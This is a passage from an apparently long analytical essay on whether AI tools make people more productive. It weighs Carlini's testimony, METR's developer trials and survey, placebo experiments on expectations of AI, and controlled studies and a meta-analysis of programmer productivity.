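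Goldman thinks past records may be the best guide of the five, because claims that only experts can judge today often become easy to judge later. Most people cannot now assess an astronomer's prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone in the city on that day will know whether it was right. Predictions about what language models will be able to do can be scored in the same way, and some people have built up long forecasting records. But if a programmer says that a model made her 50% more productive last year, waiting does not help, because nobody can ever observe how much she would have done without it. A good record of predicting benchmark scores therefore only indirectly supports someone's opinion about productivity.

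### Carlini's fifty conversations

Interested witnesses deserve somewhat more weight when they say or do things that would be unlikely if their claims were false. They can make statements against their own interests, make sacrifices, give specific examples that others can reproduce, or point to predictions that came true. Carlini's August 2024 blog post, *How I Use "AI"*, is a good test case because he had an interest in the technology and had spent his career exposing its faults.

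In his research, Carlini mostly develops attacks on machine learning systems. He once bought expired web domains, which gave him control of 0.01% of the images in datasets that developers use for training. He and his co-authors also recovered personal information from GPT-2, an early language model. In *How I Use "AI" by Nicholas Carlini*, Willison (2024) says Carlini understands the technology's flaws more deeply than most people do. But Carlini worked for Google DeepMind when the post appeared, and Google sells language models.

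Carlini's post describes 50 conversations in which models helped him to program, learn unfamiliar tools and automate dull jobs. In the introduction, which Swann (2024) reads out in the podcast episode *How I use AI*, Carlini estimates that he is at least 50% faster at writing code. But in the conclusion, which Hasnain (2024) reproduces in *How I Use "AI"*, Carlini says the models have made him at least 50% more productive as a programmer on a typical project.

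Even if both figures are right, they cover only part of his work. If programming takes up half of his time and he now does it 1.5 times as fast, his old week's work takes five-sixths as long, a productivity gain of 20%. He also built several things he would not otherwise have attempted, and the 20% does not include whatever they were worth.

He told the podcast Latent Space that his daily work consists of showing why people probably shouldn't use these models in many situations, and that this might give him "a little bit of credibility". It does give him some, but his professional interests and his praise do not really conflict, because research on attacking language models matters more when many people use them. His concessions are more persuasive. He wrote that the models could solve only the easy tasks, the sort an undergraduate could manage in a few hours, and not the interesting parts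 of his job. He had also built one of his main examples, a web quiz, with GPT-4, which belongs to his employer's rival OpenAI.

Carlini's change of mind is better evidence still. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, he admits that from about 2018 to 2021 he regarded language models as "fun toys" with no practical use. He worked at Google throughout that period and still did when he wrote the post, so working there cannot by itself explain why his opinion changed. The comparison is imperfect, because Google had a much larger stake in chatbots after ChatGPT succeeded than before.

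The post involved little sacrifice on Carlini's part. He had spent at least a few hours a week with the models for a year, but people spend that kind of time on entertaining tools as well as useful ones. His later move to Anthropic is hard to use as evidence either way. He gave up plans for a new security nonprofit that had potential funders, which suggests that he took the technology seriously, but he
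chose a company whose success would make him richer.

The examples are the strongest part of Carlini's evidence. He published the conversations, and the one behind the quiz runs to 30,000 words, so readers can see what he asked for and what he got. But he picked the 50 conversations because they had helped, so readers can't see the failures. He says they were less than 2% of his uses, which implies more than 2,500 in all. He partly made up for this selection with a public benchmark built from tasks he had needed to do. According to Latent Space, every model failed many of its tests.

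Walton's distinction therefore separates the post's conversations from its 50% figure. The conversations are good evidence that in mid-2024 a skilled programmer could get real help from models of GPT-4's generation, and a financial stake in Google wouldn't make them weaker evidence. But Carlini did not derive the 50% figure from timings, so readers have only his word for it.

Carlini's record of predictions is mixed, because he was too sceptical about language models for years. In November 2025 he predicted in *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025) that they would soon be able to find and exploit unknown security flaws. About four months later he showed Claude doing so on stage, according to *fun toys* (2026), a blog post about his career. One of the flaws had been in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, since 2003. By then he worked for the company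 that makes Claude, but that doesn't affect whether the flaws were real. The prediction supports his judgement of what the models can do more than his estimate of his own productivity.

In the November essay Carlini also told readers that he would gain financially from the success of language models, and that this should affect how they read him. This disclosure helps readers place him in the right row of the table above, but it does not move him to a better one. The essay's long list of harms is also not testimony against interest about whether the models are useful. Carlini deliberately chose harms that arise because the models work, such as malware that reads a victim's files and writes a personal blackmail letter, so warning about them also implies that the models are capable.

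### What insiders know

People inside AI companies can reasonably reply that they have used the best models longest, often getting access months before anyone else, and know how to get good results from them. A sceptic who tried a free chatbot twice has no stake in the answer, but also has little basis for judging how productive the models make people.

A witness's knowledge of a tool raises the likelihood ratio of their praise, and their interest in it lowers that ratio. Suppose an insider who knows the tool well would praise it with probability 0.98 if the productivity gain is large and, because of bias, with probability 0.40 if it is not. The insider's praise still raises a 50% probability of a large gain to 71%. A neutral outsider who can barely tell good tools from bad might praise it with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, which would raise the same 50% only to 60%, so a listener who ignored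 the insider and believed the outsider would be discarding the stronger evidence.

The value of an experienced user's judgement depends on whether long use makes people better judges. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, asks why an expert's judgement should count even as provisional evidence. In computer security, a good reason is that others can test what the expert reports. It also takes an expert to make the comparison that *fun toys* quotes from Carlini, who says that, given equal time, he would still beat the model on a self-contained program of 300 lines, but that he cannot read every file in the Linux kernel and the model can.

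Insiders have a smaller advantage in judging productivity. They know what the models did for them, but like outsiders, they don't observe how much they would have done without them. Their claims about unreleased models are also hard to test in time, because outsiders can try a model only after its release, when insiders may already be praising the next one.

Insiders also do unusual work. Carlini told Latent Space that he probably uses models very differently from most people, since he picks his own tools and works mostly on small projects. He could easily imagine that someone at a big company, with 100 million lines of old proprietary code, might be unable to use models as he did. He wanted to hear from such people what had worked for them instead of guessing.

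## Can people tell how much faster AI makes them?

People with no stake in AI can also be wrong about how much it helps them. The best evidence comes from the METR trial which found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. When METR asked the programmers afterwards, they thought, on average, that AI had made them faster.

### Sixteen programmers and 246 tasks

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. The projects were ten years old on average and had over a million lines of code. The programmers had worked on them for five years on average. METR paid them by the hour, at the same rate whether or not AI helped.

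The programmers listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split any that would take more than two hours. Before a random draw decided whether they could use AI on a task, they forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. They finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent, and ran it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet, which were then among the best models for programming. The trial ran from February to June 2025, but the programmers did most of the tasks in the first two months.

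The programmers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including any changes that a reviewer asked for. Because the tasks differed in length, Becker and colleagues used the forecasts to adjust for difficulty:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the programmer could use it and 0 if not, and the proportional change in time is e^β − 1. This gave the 19% slowdown, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The unadjusted difference was larger, at 34%, because the tasks randomly assigned to AI were slightly harder.

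Before the trial, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. METR also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists, offered to pay them for accuracy, and asked them to predict the result. They were even further out. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the averages imply these times:

| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI |
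|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning specialists' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The programmers were wrong about whether AI was helping them overall, even though they had themselves reported the times that revealed the slowdown. They were fairly good at judging how long one task would take compared with another, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They also had some sense of where AI would help, as Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on tasks where the programmers expected to save at least a third of their time.

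METR considers this misjudgement better established than the slowdown itself. The interval for the slowdown comes close to zero, but even its lower end is far from a 20% saving. In a note on how it presented the trial, METR (2025) writes that the misjudgement also seemed more likely to recur in other settings than the exact 19% slowdown.

### Why they were slower, and what critics doubt

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was the programmers' optimism. They could have stopped using AI at any time, and presumably would have used it less if they had noticed it was slowing them down. The other four were the programmers' familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the unreliability of the models, and the models' lack of information that the programmers knew but had never written down. The programmers accepted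 fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the code away and writing it himself.

The trial was too small to test these causes separately, so the evidence for each is only suggestive. But several of them would matter much less to someone starting a new program or working on unfamiliar code. One participant thought AI had saved him three hours on a task involving Git hooks, a tool he had never worked with.

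The trial had only 16 participants, who may not be typical. In a later version of the paper, Becker and colleagues added that heavy users of AI may have been less willing to take part. The programmers may also not have learned to use the tools well. Only 44% had used Cursor before, and the one person with more than 50 hours' experience of it was faster with AI. But that is only one person, whose skill at working without AI may also have faded. Participants who had used Cursor before the trial were slowed down about as much as those who had not.

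*I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* raises a different problem. The participant held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. Large, open-ended jobs on new code were also left out because they were hard to describe in advance, although AI might have helped more with them. The participant could accept having been slower in the trial but found a slowdown with newer models much harder to believe, and warned against citing the result three months later.

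That warning was sensible, since METR's repeat of the trial with later tools suggested a speed gain. But the participant's confidence in the newer models was based on the same kind of impression that had misled the group.

Most of these objections apply more to the slowdown than to the misjudgement. Holding back tasks cannot explain the wrong forecasts, because the programmers made a separate forecast for each task they did submit. It might explain part of the later estimate if some of them were thinking of their work as a whole, although METR asked about the tasks in the trial. Careless timekeeping is also unlikely to explain the error. Becker and colleagues found a 24% slowdown using the reported times and a 25% slowdown on the same tasks using the length of the screen recordings.

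### Seconds saved on simple tasks

The programmers were experts doing difficult work with tools that many of them had only just learned. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same error among ordinary people doing very simple tasks, in three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants in the United States. The 24 tasks included adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake and writing a short thank-you message. The AI was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in a chat window beside the question.

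In the main comparison, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take, and a second group of 1,001 did them. People in the second group were randomly assigned to use the chatbot or work alone.

| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Measured | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

The measured saving was small enough to be due to chance. People predicted their unaided time well, and nearly all the error came from the time with AI, which was twice as long as they expected. They expected less from help in general, predicting a saving of only about 11 seconds when Yu and colleagues asked about help from a highly intelligent fellow participant.

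On the easier half of the tasks, AI made people ten seconds slower. Typing a sum like "27 + 56" into a chat window takes much of the effort of adding the numbers. People spent longer writing prompts than reading answers, even though 41% of the prompts were copies of the instructions.

In another of the studies, participants could choose whether to use the chatbot. They used it on 47% of tasks, while a separate group had predicted they would want it for 33%. On the easier tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%.

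The third study tested whether experience corrects the error. Some participants first did two tasks with AI and others did two without it. Everyone then did two easy tasks, with or without AI as they chose. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster, although the people who chose AI took about seven seconds longer on average. Those who had started alone chose AI no less often than a control group did, so the difference came from the early use of AI.

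This may be inertia, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment took place in one session, so it cannot show that people go on misjudging AI after months of use. The participants also had little reason to hurry or to care about the answers, and the tasks were so short that typing a prompt could cancel any benefit. A coding agent that works alone for three hours is a very different tool. The studies are better evidence about how people judge AI than about how much time it saves on serious work.

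### Help that did not exist

Expectation alone might produce the error. Researchers can test this with a placebo, by telling people that AI is helping them when it is not.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) asked people to unscramble words online. In the first experiment, with 369 participants, some believed that an AI was adjusting the difficulty to their mistakes, and others that it was reading their stress through a webcam. A third group expected no help. All of them got the same puzzles. Compared with the third group, people who believed the AI was adjusting to their mistakes expected to perform better and rated their own performance higher afterwards. The webcam story had no clear effect in that experiment. In a second experiment, 100 people tried the puzzles both with and without the pretended help,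 and the webcam story raised their ratings of their own performance. The error rates did not differ significantly in either experiment.

Warnings do little to lower such expectations. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (*AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, 2023) attached electrodes to people's fingers and told them that an AI would use the readings to adjust the pace of a letter-recognition task. They told about half the participants that the system had improved earlier users' performance, and the rest that it had worsened performance. Both groups expected to be faster with the AI. On a scale where 50 meant no difference and 100 meant faster, the average rating was 62.5 before the task and 54.6 after. In an online follow-up, people who had to pass a quiz on the negative description still expected the AI to speed them up.

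The participants in the laboratory really were slightly faster when they thought the AI was on, at 604 milliseconds per response compared with 611, perhaps because they concentrated harder. The scale had no units, so it is hard to say whether 54.6 was an exaggeration of this 1% improvement. The experiment is good evidence that people expect too much of AI, but weak evidence that they misjudge it after using it.

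A more recent experiment points to the same distinction. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse and told them in two of three rounds that AI was improving it. The students expected to do better in those rounds. But afterwards they rated the mouse no easier to use and the work no less demanding, and their clicking was no faster or more accurate. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and the questionnaires after each round had no question about how much speed the students had gained.

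Expectation alone therefore raises forecasts fairly reliably, but its effect on later judgements is uncertain. The programmers in METR's trial hardly changed their minds. They expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards estimated that they had saved 20%. Perhaps their belief lasted because the help was real. Someone who watches a model write a page of code in seconds sees more evidence of progress than someone using an ordinary mouse, even if they later have to delete much of the code.

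### What 349 technical workers reported

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people who use AI in technical work, including 87 software engineers and 129 academics and doctoral students. Coding agents were much better by then than during the trial a year earlier. The median estimate of AI's effect was 3x for speed but only 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on which of three ways METR asked about value.

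One question asked how long it would have taken to produce equally valuable work without AI. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement. The third asked what fraction of the value would have remained without AI. The first and third questions should have given roughly the same result but did not, so at least some of the answers depended on the wording.

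METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR tentatively suggests that they knew about the trial and so lowered their estimates, making them more accurate. But they may have lowered them too much, or AI may be less useful for their work. METR can't tell which explanation is right, because it had no independent measure of what anyone in the survey produced.

METR looked closely at the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. Another two described work that METR doubted the agents could do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive quantity of useful work, though METR thought this was a gain in speed or volume more than in value. The remaining two gave too little detail to judge. This was an informal check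 of the most extreme answers, so it cannot show how wrong the typical answer was.

The sample is also a weak guide to technical workers in general. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, though the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. People with strong views about AI may have been more willing to finish a long survey. METR warns that the answers are "not necessarily grounded in reality" and that respondents might have given lower figures if they had thought for longer. It still considers averages of this size plausible.

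Respondents also estimated that in March 2025, when the trial took place, AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3. The programmers in the trial believed something similar about their speed, but measurements showed they were wrong. The survey respondents did different work, so their estimate may be right, but they had no better way of knowing than the programmers did.

The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary for a month to keep their AI tools. That suggests people's estimates are sincere, but it is weaker evidence that they are accurate, since someone who overestimates a tool will also be willing to pay too much for it. METR puts little weight on the figure, partly because it used an AI model to estimate the salaries.

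### Where the error comes from

The simplest explanation is that people mistake ease for speed. When Yu and colleagues assigned people to use AI, the average mental effort they reported fell from 2.36 to 1.74 on a seven-point scale, although they saved hardly any time. A programmer in METR's trial said work with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the participants kept using Cursor. That could be sensible even for someone it slows down, because easier work is worth something. Preferring easier work becomes a mistake about productivity only when people report the ease as time saved.

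Yu and colleagues also use earlier psychological research to suggest why forecasts go wrong. How long a task seems to take depends partly on how pleasant and demanding it is. People also tend to predict that activities will be quick when they can't picture them in detail, and many have little experience of doing a whole task with AI. They may imagine the answer appearing but leave out the work of writing the prompt. Yu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

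People may also forget the time they spend waiting for AI and checking its work. In the screen recordings of METR's trial, programmers with AI spent about 4% of their time waiting for output and 9% reviewing and cleaning it up. That is about 15 minutes of a 119-minute task. A programmer who forgot all of it would remember the task as taking 104 minutes, still well above the 80 minutes that the average estimate implies. So forgetting this time could explain less than half of the gap between actual and estimated times, though the recordings covered only some of the tasks.

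When people estimate their own speed, they may leave out the checking that other people do. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, compares a 2025 survey, in which most programmers said they felt more productive, with records from the software company Faros AI, which showed a steep rise in the time that code reviews took.

People can also report a very high figure without misjudging time if they use AI for extra tasks, like the unrequested dashboard described earlier. In an example from METR, an academic spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI saves no time on the rest of the week, the academic can truthfully report a speed gain of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times. Extra tasks like this probably contributed to the threefold median in the survey. They can't explain much of the error in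 the 2025 trial, because the programmers fixed their list of tasks before they knew which ones they could do with AI. The programmers could still do a more thorough job with AI, but those who said they had were slowed down less than the others.

### Mistakes without a motive

The programmers in METR's trial and the people who added 27 and 56 in an online study were not selling AI, so their errors are evidence that incentives don't explain the whole gap between what people say about AI and what researchers measure. An employee of an AI company who reports an implausible gain may be making the same honest mistake.

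Honest misjudgement also makes praise from disinterested users weaker evidence. In the previous section's invented example, a neutral witness had a 20% chance of praising a tool that brings no large gain. If honest misjudgement raises that chance to 60%, the neutral witness's praise raises belief in the tool from 50% to only 57%, about the same as the interested witness's praise did. So a user's estimate of their own speed is not much more trustworthy just because they own no shares in an AI company.

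But incentives may still have an indirect effect. Kloft's participants expected AI to help even after the researchers told them it would not, so they probably arrived with that belief. If they picked it up from advertising or excited news reports, then people with a stake in AI influenced the judgement of people without one. None of these experiments traced the source of the expectations, which could also have been good experiences with other software.

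Forecasts of the results of METR's trial allow a rough comparison between people with different stakes in AI. The machine learning specialists included staff of leading AI companies as well as academics, while the economists were mostly academics and doctoral students. Becker and colleagues report that the specialists predicted an average time saving of 38% and the economists 39%. If a stake in AI had inflated forecasts, the specialists should have predicted the larger saving. However, METR did not publish separate averages for company staff and academics. It had also offered both groups money for accuracy, so the same specialists might still give a higher figure to an investor.

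## What do controlled studies by outside researchers find?

Controlled studies compare work done with AI to similar work done without it, so they do not depend on people's impressions of their own speed. Most such studies by researchers outside the AI companies have found that AI helps. The gains are largest on short tasks that the researchers assigned. The effects become smaller and less certain as the work gets closer to an ordinary job.

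### Writers, call-centre staff and consultants

Three early studies are still among the best known, although the tools they tested are now more than three years old. In one of them, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang asked 444 professionals with college degrees to do writing tasks online, some with ChatGPT and some without. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), which reviews this research, reports that ChatGPT raised the quality of the writing by about 0.45 standard deviations and cut the time taken by about 0.83 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people's results differ from one another. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.45 lifts the average person above about two-thirds of those who worked without ChatGPT.

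Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support staff whose employer introduced an assistant based on GPT-3. Staff resolved 15% more issues per hour on average when they had it. The employer introduced the tool in stages, without randomising who got it first, and the economists compared staff who had it with those still waiting. If managers gave it first to teams that were already improving, the 15% is too high. But the study covered people doing their real jobs, which most trials don't.

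Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% better. The researchers also included one business problem that they expected the model to get wrong. On that problem, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. Some of them probably accepted a plausible wrong answer from the model when they would otherwise have solved the problem themselves. The average gain in a study like this depends heavily on the mix of tasks the researchers choose.

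In all three studies, the people who were weakest without AI gained most. Novice support staff improved by 30% to 34%, while the most experienced staff hardly improved. Among the consultants, the lower half improved by about 43% and the upper half by 17%. So the average gain in one group of workers may be a poor guide to the gain in a more skilled group.

### Ordinary adults and students

Cruces and his co-authors tested whether AI also narrows the gap between people with different levels of education. Between September and November 2025, they gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. The participants had to study several sources of information and write a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. Some of them, chosen at random, got an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The best performers earned gift cards worth about $18,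 more than fifteen hours' pay at the local minimum wage.

AI raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and by 0.83 among those with more. The more educated group's lead shrank from 0.55 standard deviations without AI to 0.14 with it. These effects are very large. Development organisations, not AI companies, funded the study.

But the whole experiment took 21 minutes on average, and it tested reading, reasoning and writing on a self-contained problem, the kind of task language models do well. Cruces and colleagues found that people who relied heavily on the assistant scored well even when they put in little effort, so the scores partly measure GPT-4.1's performance.

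The participants then answered further questions about the problem without AI. If those who had used the assistant had just copied from it, they should have done worse than those who had worked alone. They did no worse, and those with less education did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. So at least some of them had understood what they sent to the imaginary boss.

Weaker performers don't always gain the most. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had 179 students at Texas A&M University spend three days teaching themselves how language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except a language model. The ChatGPT group did better in the exam on average, but the gains went mostly to students who were good at prompting the model and checking its answers. Students who were bad at this gained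 little or did worse. Students' grades and earlier knowledge didn't predict who would benefit.

An exam measures learning more than productivity, and the design was artificial in one respect, because these students had to choose between a chatbot and books and colleagues, while people at work can use them all. Cruces and colleagues cite a trial closer to business life, which gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI assistant for business advice. On average, the assistant had no significant effect on revenue or profit, but entrepreneurs who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost.

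### Fourteen studies of programmers

Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, searched four databases for work published up to 5 December 2025. They found 14 studies that measured programmers' productivity with and without AI, ten of them randomised trials. They left out studies that relied on programmers' own estimates.

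Some of the studies measured minutes per task and others counted commits, which are saved changes to a program. To compare them, Maier and colleagues converted each result into a standard measure called Hedges' g:

g = J × (average with AI − average without AI) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is the typical spread within the two groups. J corrects for a slight overestimate of the effect size in small samples (with 20 people in total, J is about 0.96). When the outcome is time, the sign is reversed, so a positive g always means AI helped.

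The pooled estimate was a g of 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.58. Converting this to a percentage requires knowing how much the programmers' results varied. For a task that takes 100 minutes on average, a g of 0.33 is a saving of about 10 minutes if the standard deviation is 30 minutes, and about 20 minutes if it is 60.

The average also covers very different results. Maier and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies from study to study with a standard deviation of about 0.47, which is more than the average effect itself. If the effects follow a bell curve, AI would lower productivity in about a quarter of settings. The setting of the study explained roughly a third of the variation:

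| Setting | Studies | What they measured | Average g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7 | Time | 0.73 |
| Enterprise | 3 | Time, commits or lines of code | 0.19 |
| Open-source | 4 | Commits in three, time in one | 0.01 |

Only the laboratory figure differs significantly from zero, probably because laboratory tasks are short and tidy, while programmers at work have to deal with old code, colleagues and quality checks. Maier and colleagues conclude that laboratory experiments may overestimate what companies can expect.

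That is probably right, but the table exaggerates the contrast. All the laboratory studies timed people on set tasks, while most of the others counted output. As the first section explained, a speed gain on one task can be much larger than the gain in a person's output, even in the same workplace. The scale also makes field results look small. Everyone in a laboratory does similar tasks, so the standard deviation is low and even a modest time saving gives a high g. Real projects differ greatly in how many commits they receive, which raises the standard deviation and lowers g. The enterprise group includes trials in which AI increased the number of completed tasks by 26%, which most employers would consider a very good result.

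The enterprise average also comes from only three studies and is not significantly different from zero. Its p-value implies a confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.7, so the true effect in companies could be a loss or a gain as large as in the laboratory.

Study quality raises a further doubt. Maier and colleagues rated each study's risk of bias, using standard checklists for flaws such as participants departing from their assigned condition. The average g was 0.08 in lower-risk studies and 0.50 in higher-risk ones. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089), but there were too few studies to conclude from this, as Maier and colleagues do, that the findings hold regardless of study quality. The lower-risk studies alone don't establish any gain, since their interval runs from −0.29 to 0.45.

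All seven laboratory studies had a high risk of bias, so these data can't show whether the setting or the study quality matters more. AI may help more with simple tasks, or careless experiments may have made it look that way. The two studies with the most influence on the pooled result were both among these seven, though the average stays positive and significant if either one is left out. The pool also includes trials that AI vendors ran, so the meta-analysis is more independent than some of the studies in it.

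### Are disappointing studies missing?

One sign of selective reporting is that small studies show larger effects than big ones. Egger's test, which checks for this pattern, gave strong evidence of it here (p < 0.001).

A second method, trim-and-fill, gave the opposite result. It estimates how many missing studies would explain the lopsided pattern, then adds imaginary ones to restore the balance, and in this case it added none. Maier and colleagues therefore suspect that the pattern comes from real differences between the studies rather than from missing ones.

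They may be right, since most of the small studies are laboratory experiments, and AI may help more with laboratory tasks. But trim-and-fill is unreliable when true effects vary as much as they do here, so its result is not very reassuring. Few of the researchers had registered their plans in advance, so it is harder to tell whether they left anything out. The pooled 0.33 could be somewhat too high, and neither test can show by how much.

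Maier and colleagues also added the studies one at a time in order of publication. The average settled at about 0.33 and did not rise as models improved, which they think may mean that the power of the model is not what drives productivity. The evidence for this is thin, because an average of everything published so far moves slowly even if the latest results are much better. Publication dates are also a poor guide to the age of the tools, since several studies from 2024 and 2025 tested GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, when it still ran on GPT-3. The newest models in the pool were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, so the meta-analysis provides almost no evidence about the coding agents of 2026.

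In a broader review, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity, or of things related to it, in research on coding assistants. A typical study used five. They think the assistants can help, but that no simple conclusion holds in every context. The literature review in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a rollout at Microsoft, similarly describes the results of controlled experiments as mostly but not uniformly positive.

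### METR's second trial

METR's first trial, which found a 19% slowdown, is among the open-source studies in the meta-analysis. In August 2025 METR began a second trial, in which programmers could use newer coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes how the second trial went wrong.

METR (2026) used much the same design as the first trial and collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in that trial. The returning programmers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new programmers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

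Both intervals include zero, so the trial doesn't prove that AI helped either group. It also doesn't quite prove that the tools had improved, because the returning programmers' interval overlaps slightly with the one from the first trial (2% to 39% more time). METR believes that AI sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but bases this largely on conversations with the participants.

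The main problem was that some programmers refused to take part and others held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. For example, a programmer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. If AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and half the time on the other three, it cuts the total from 100 hours to 81.5, a saving of 18.5%. But if she holds back the three tasks on which AI saves the most time, METR will measure a saving of 5%. Random assignment can't correct this because it happens only after she has chosen which tasks to submit.

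Some tasks that did enter the trial were also never finished. Several programmers were less likely to finish a task when it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the remaining tasks without AI were easier than the tasks with it, which again makes AI look less useful. Other programmers said the quality of their finished work depended on whether they could use AI, for example in how many tests they wrote. Measuring time doesn't capture such differences, whether AI made the work better or worse.

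Another problem could have biased the estimate in either direction: programmers often turned to something else while an agent worked, and then found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Counting all the waiting time would make AI look slow, while counting only the minutes spent typing prompts might make it look faster than it was.

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound, but that depends on programmers knowing which tasks AI helps with most. In the first trial, programmers badly misjudged how much AI helped overall, though they were better at telling which tasks it would help with.

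The second trial offers some further support. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the published data, estimates a time saving of 6% for the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where programmers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest. We would expect this difference if the programmers were holding back the tasks on which AI would save the most time. The evidence is weak, though, because TFD did not calculate the uncertainty and chose the one-hour cutoff partly for the large difference it produced.

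TFD also roughly estimates what the trial would have found if no programmers or tasks had been missing. It assumes that half were missing and that these were like the ones in the sample that gained most, which raises the saving to about 20%. TFD deliberately leans towards high figures and doesn't offer 20% as a best guess.

The estimate isn't an upper limit either. The programmer who avoided submitting jobs that took two hours with AI and twenty without it described a 90% saving. The highest estimated saving for any programmer in the sample was 25%. If the missing tasks really did save that much time, the data contain nothing like them, and no reanalysis can recover their effect.

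### Comparing one model with another

METR's November 2026 pilot avoided these problems by giving AI to everyone. Participants all worked on the same task, so they couldn't hold back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. They had to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model extra training. People with Fable 5 made as much progress as those with the older Opus 4.6 in a little over half the time, the 1.8-fold speed-up reported earlier.

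METR published this as a research note, which gets less review than its papers, and presents it mainly as a test of the method. It covers a single task, which suits language models unusually well because a computer can immediately measure whether the script has become faster.

The design also doesn't measure the total benefit of AI. The result is consistent with Opus 4.6 making people 1.5 times as fast at this task as they would have been alone, and Fable 5 making them 2.7 times as fast. It is also consistent with Opus 4.6 slowing them to 0.9 times their normal speed, and Fable 5 making them 1.6 times as fast. A series of such experiments could track progress from model to model for years without showing how much faster people are with AI than without it.

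On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 programmers who had used the model in the three days before the ban. Most of them switched to Opus 4.8, which scores 11 points lower on a standard coding benchmark. Nobody could opt out of the ban, so the study did not have METR's problem with volunteers. To allow for anything else that changed in those weeks, Hua compared these programmers with 8,908 others who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

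Access to Fable 5 made almost no difference. The share of pull requests merged (accepted into the project) within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when programmers had access, with an interval from −1.4 to 4.3. The programmers averaged 5.0 new pull requests a day during the ban, compared with 4.8 before the model's release and 5.2 after the ban ended.

The two studies measured very different things, which may explain why this result looks hard to reconcile with a 1.8-fold speed-up. About 93% of the group's pull requests were already being merged before Fable 5 came out, so even a perfect model could have raised that rate by only seven percentage points. Merges also rarely reflected anyone else's judgement of the work. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, Hua found that authors had merged 95% themselves, typically within half an hour. The models compared were also more closely matched,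 since Opus 4.8 is newer than the Opus 4.6 in METR's pilot. Even after the ban, only 27% of the group's pull requests named Fable 5.

Counts of pull requests also treat a corrected typo and a major new feature as equal, so a programmer who used the better model to attempt harder tasks would not stand out in these data. Hua's title therefore claims more than the study can support.

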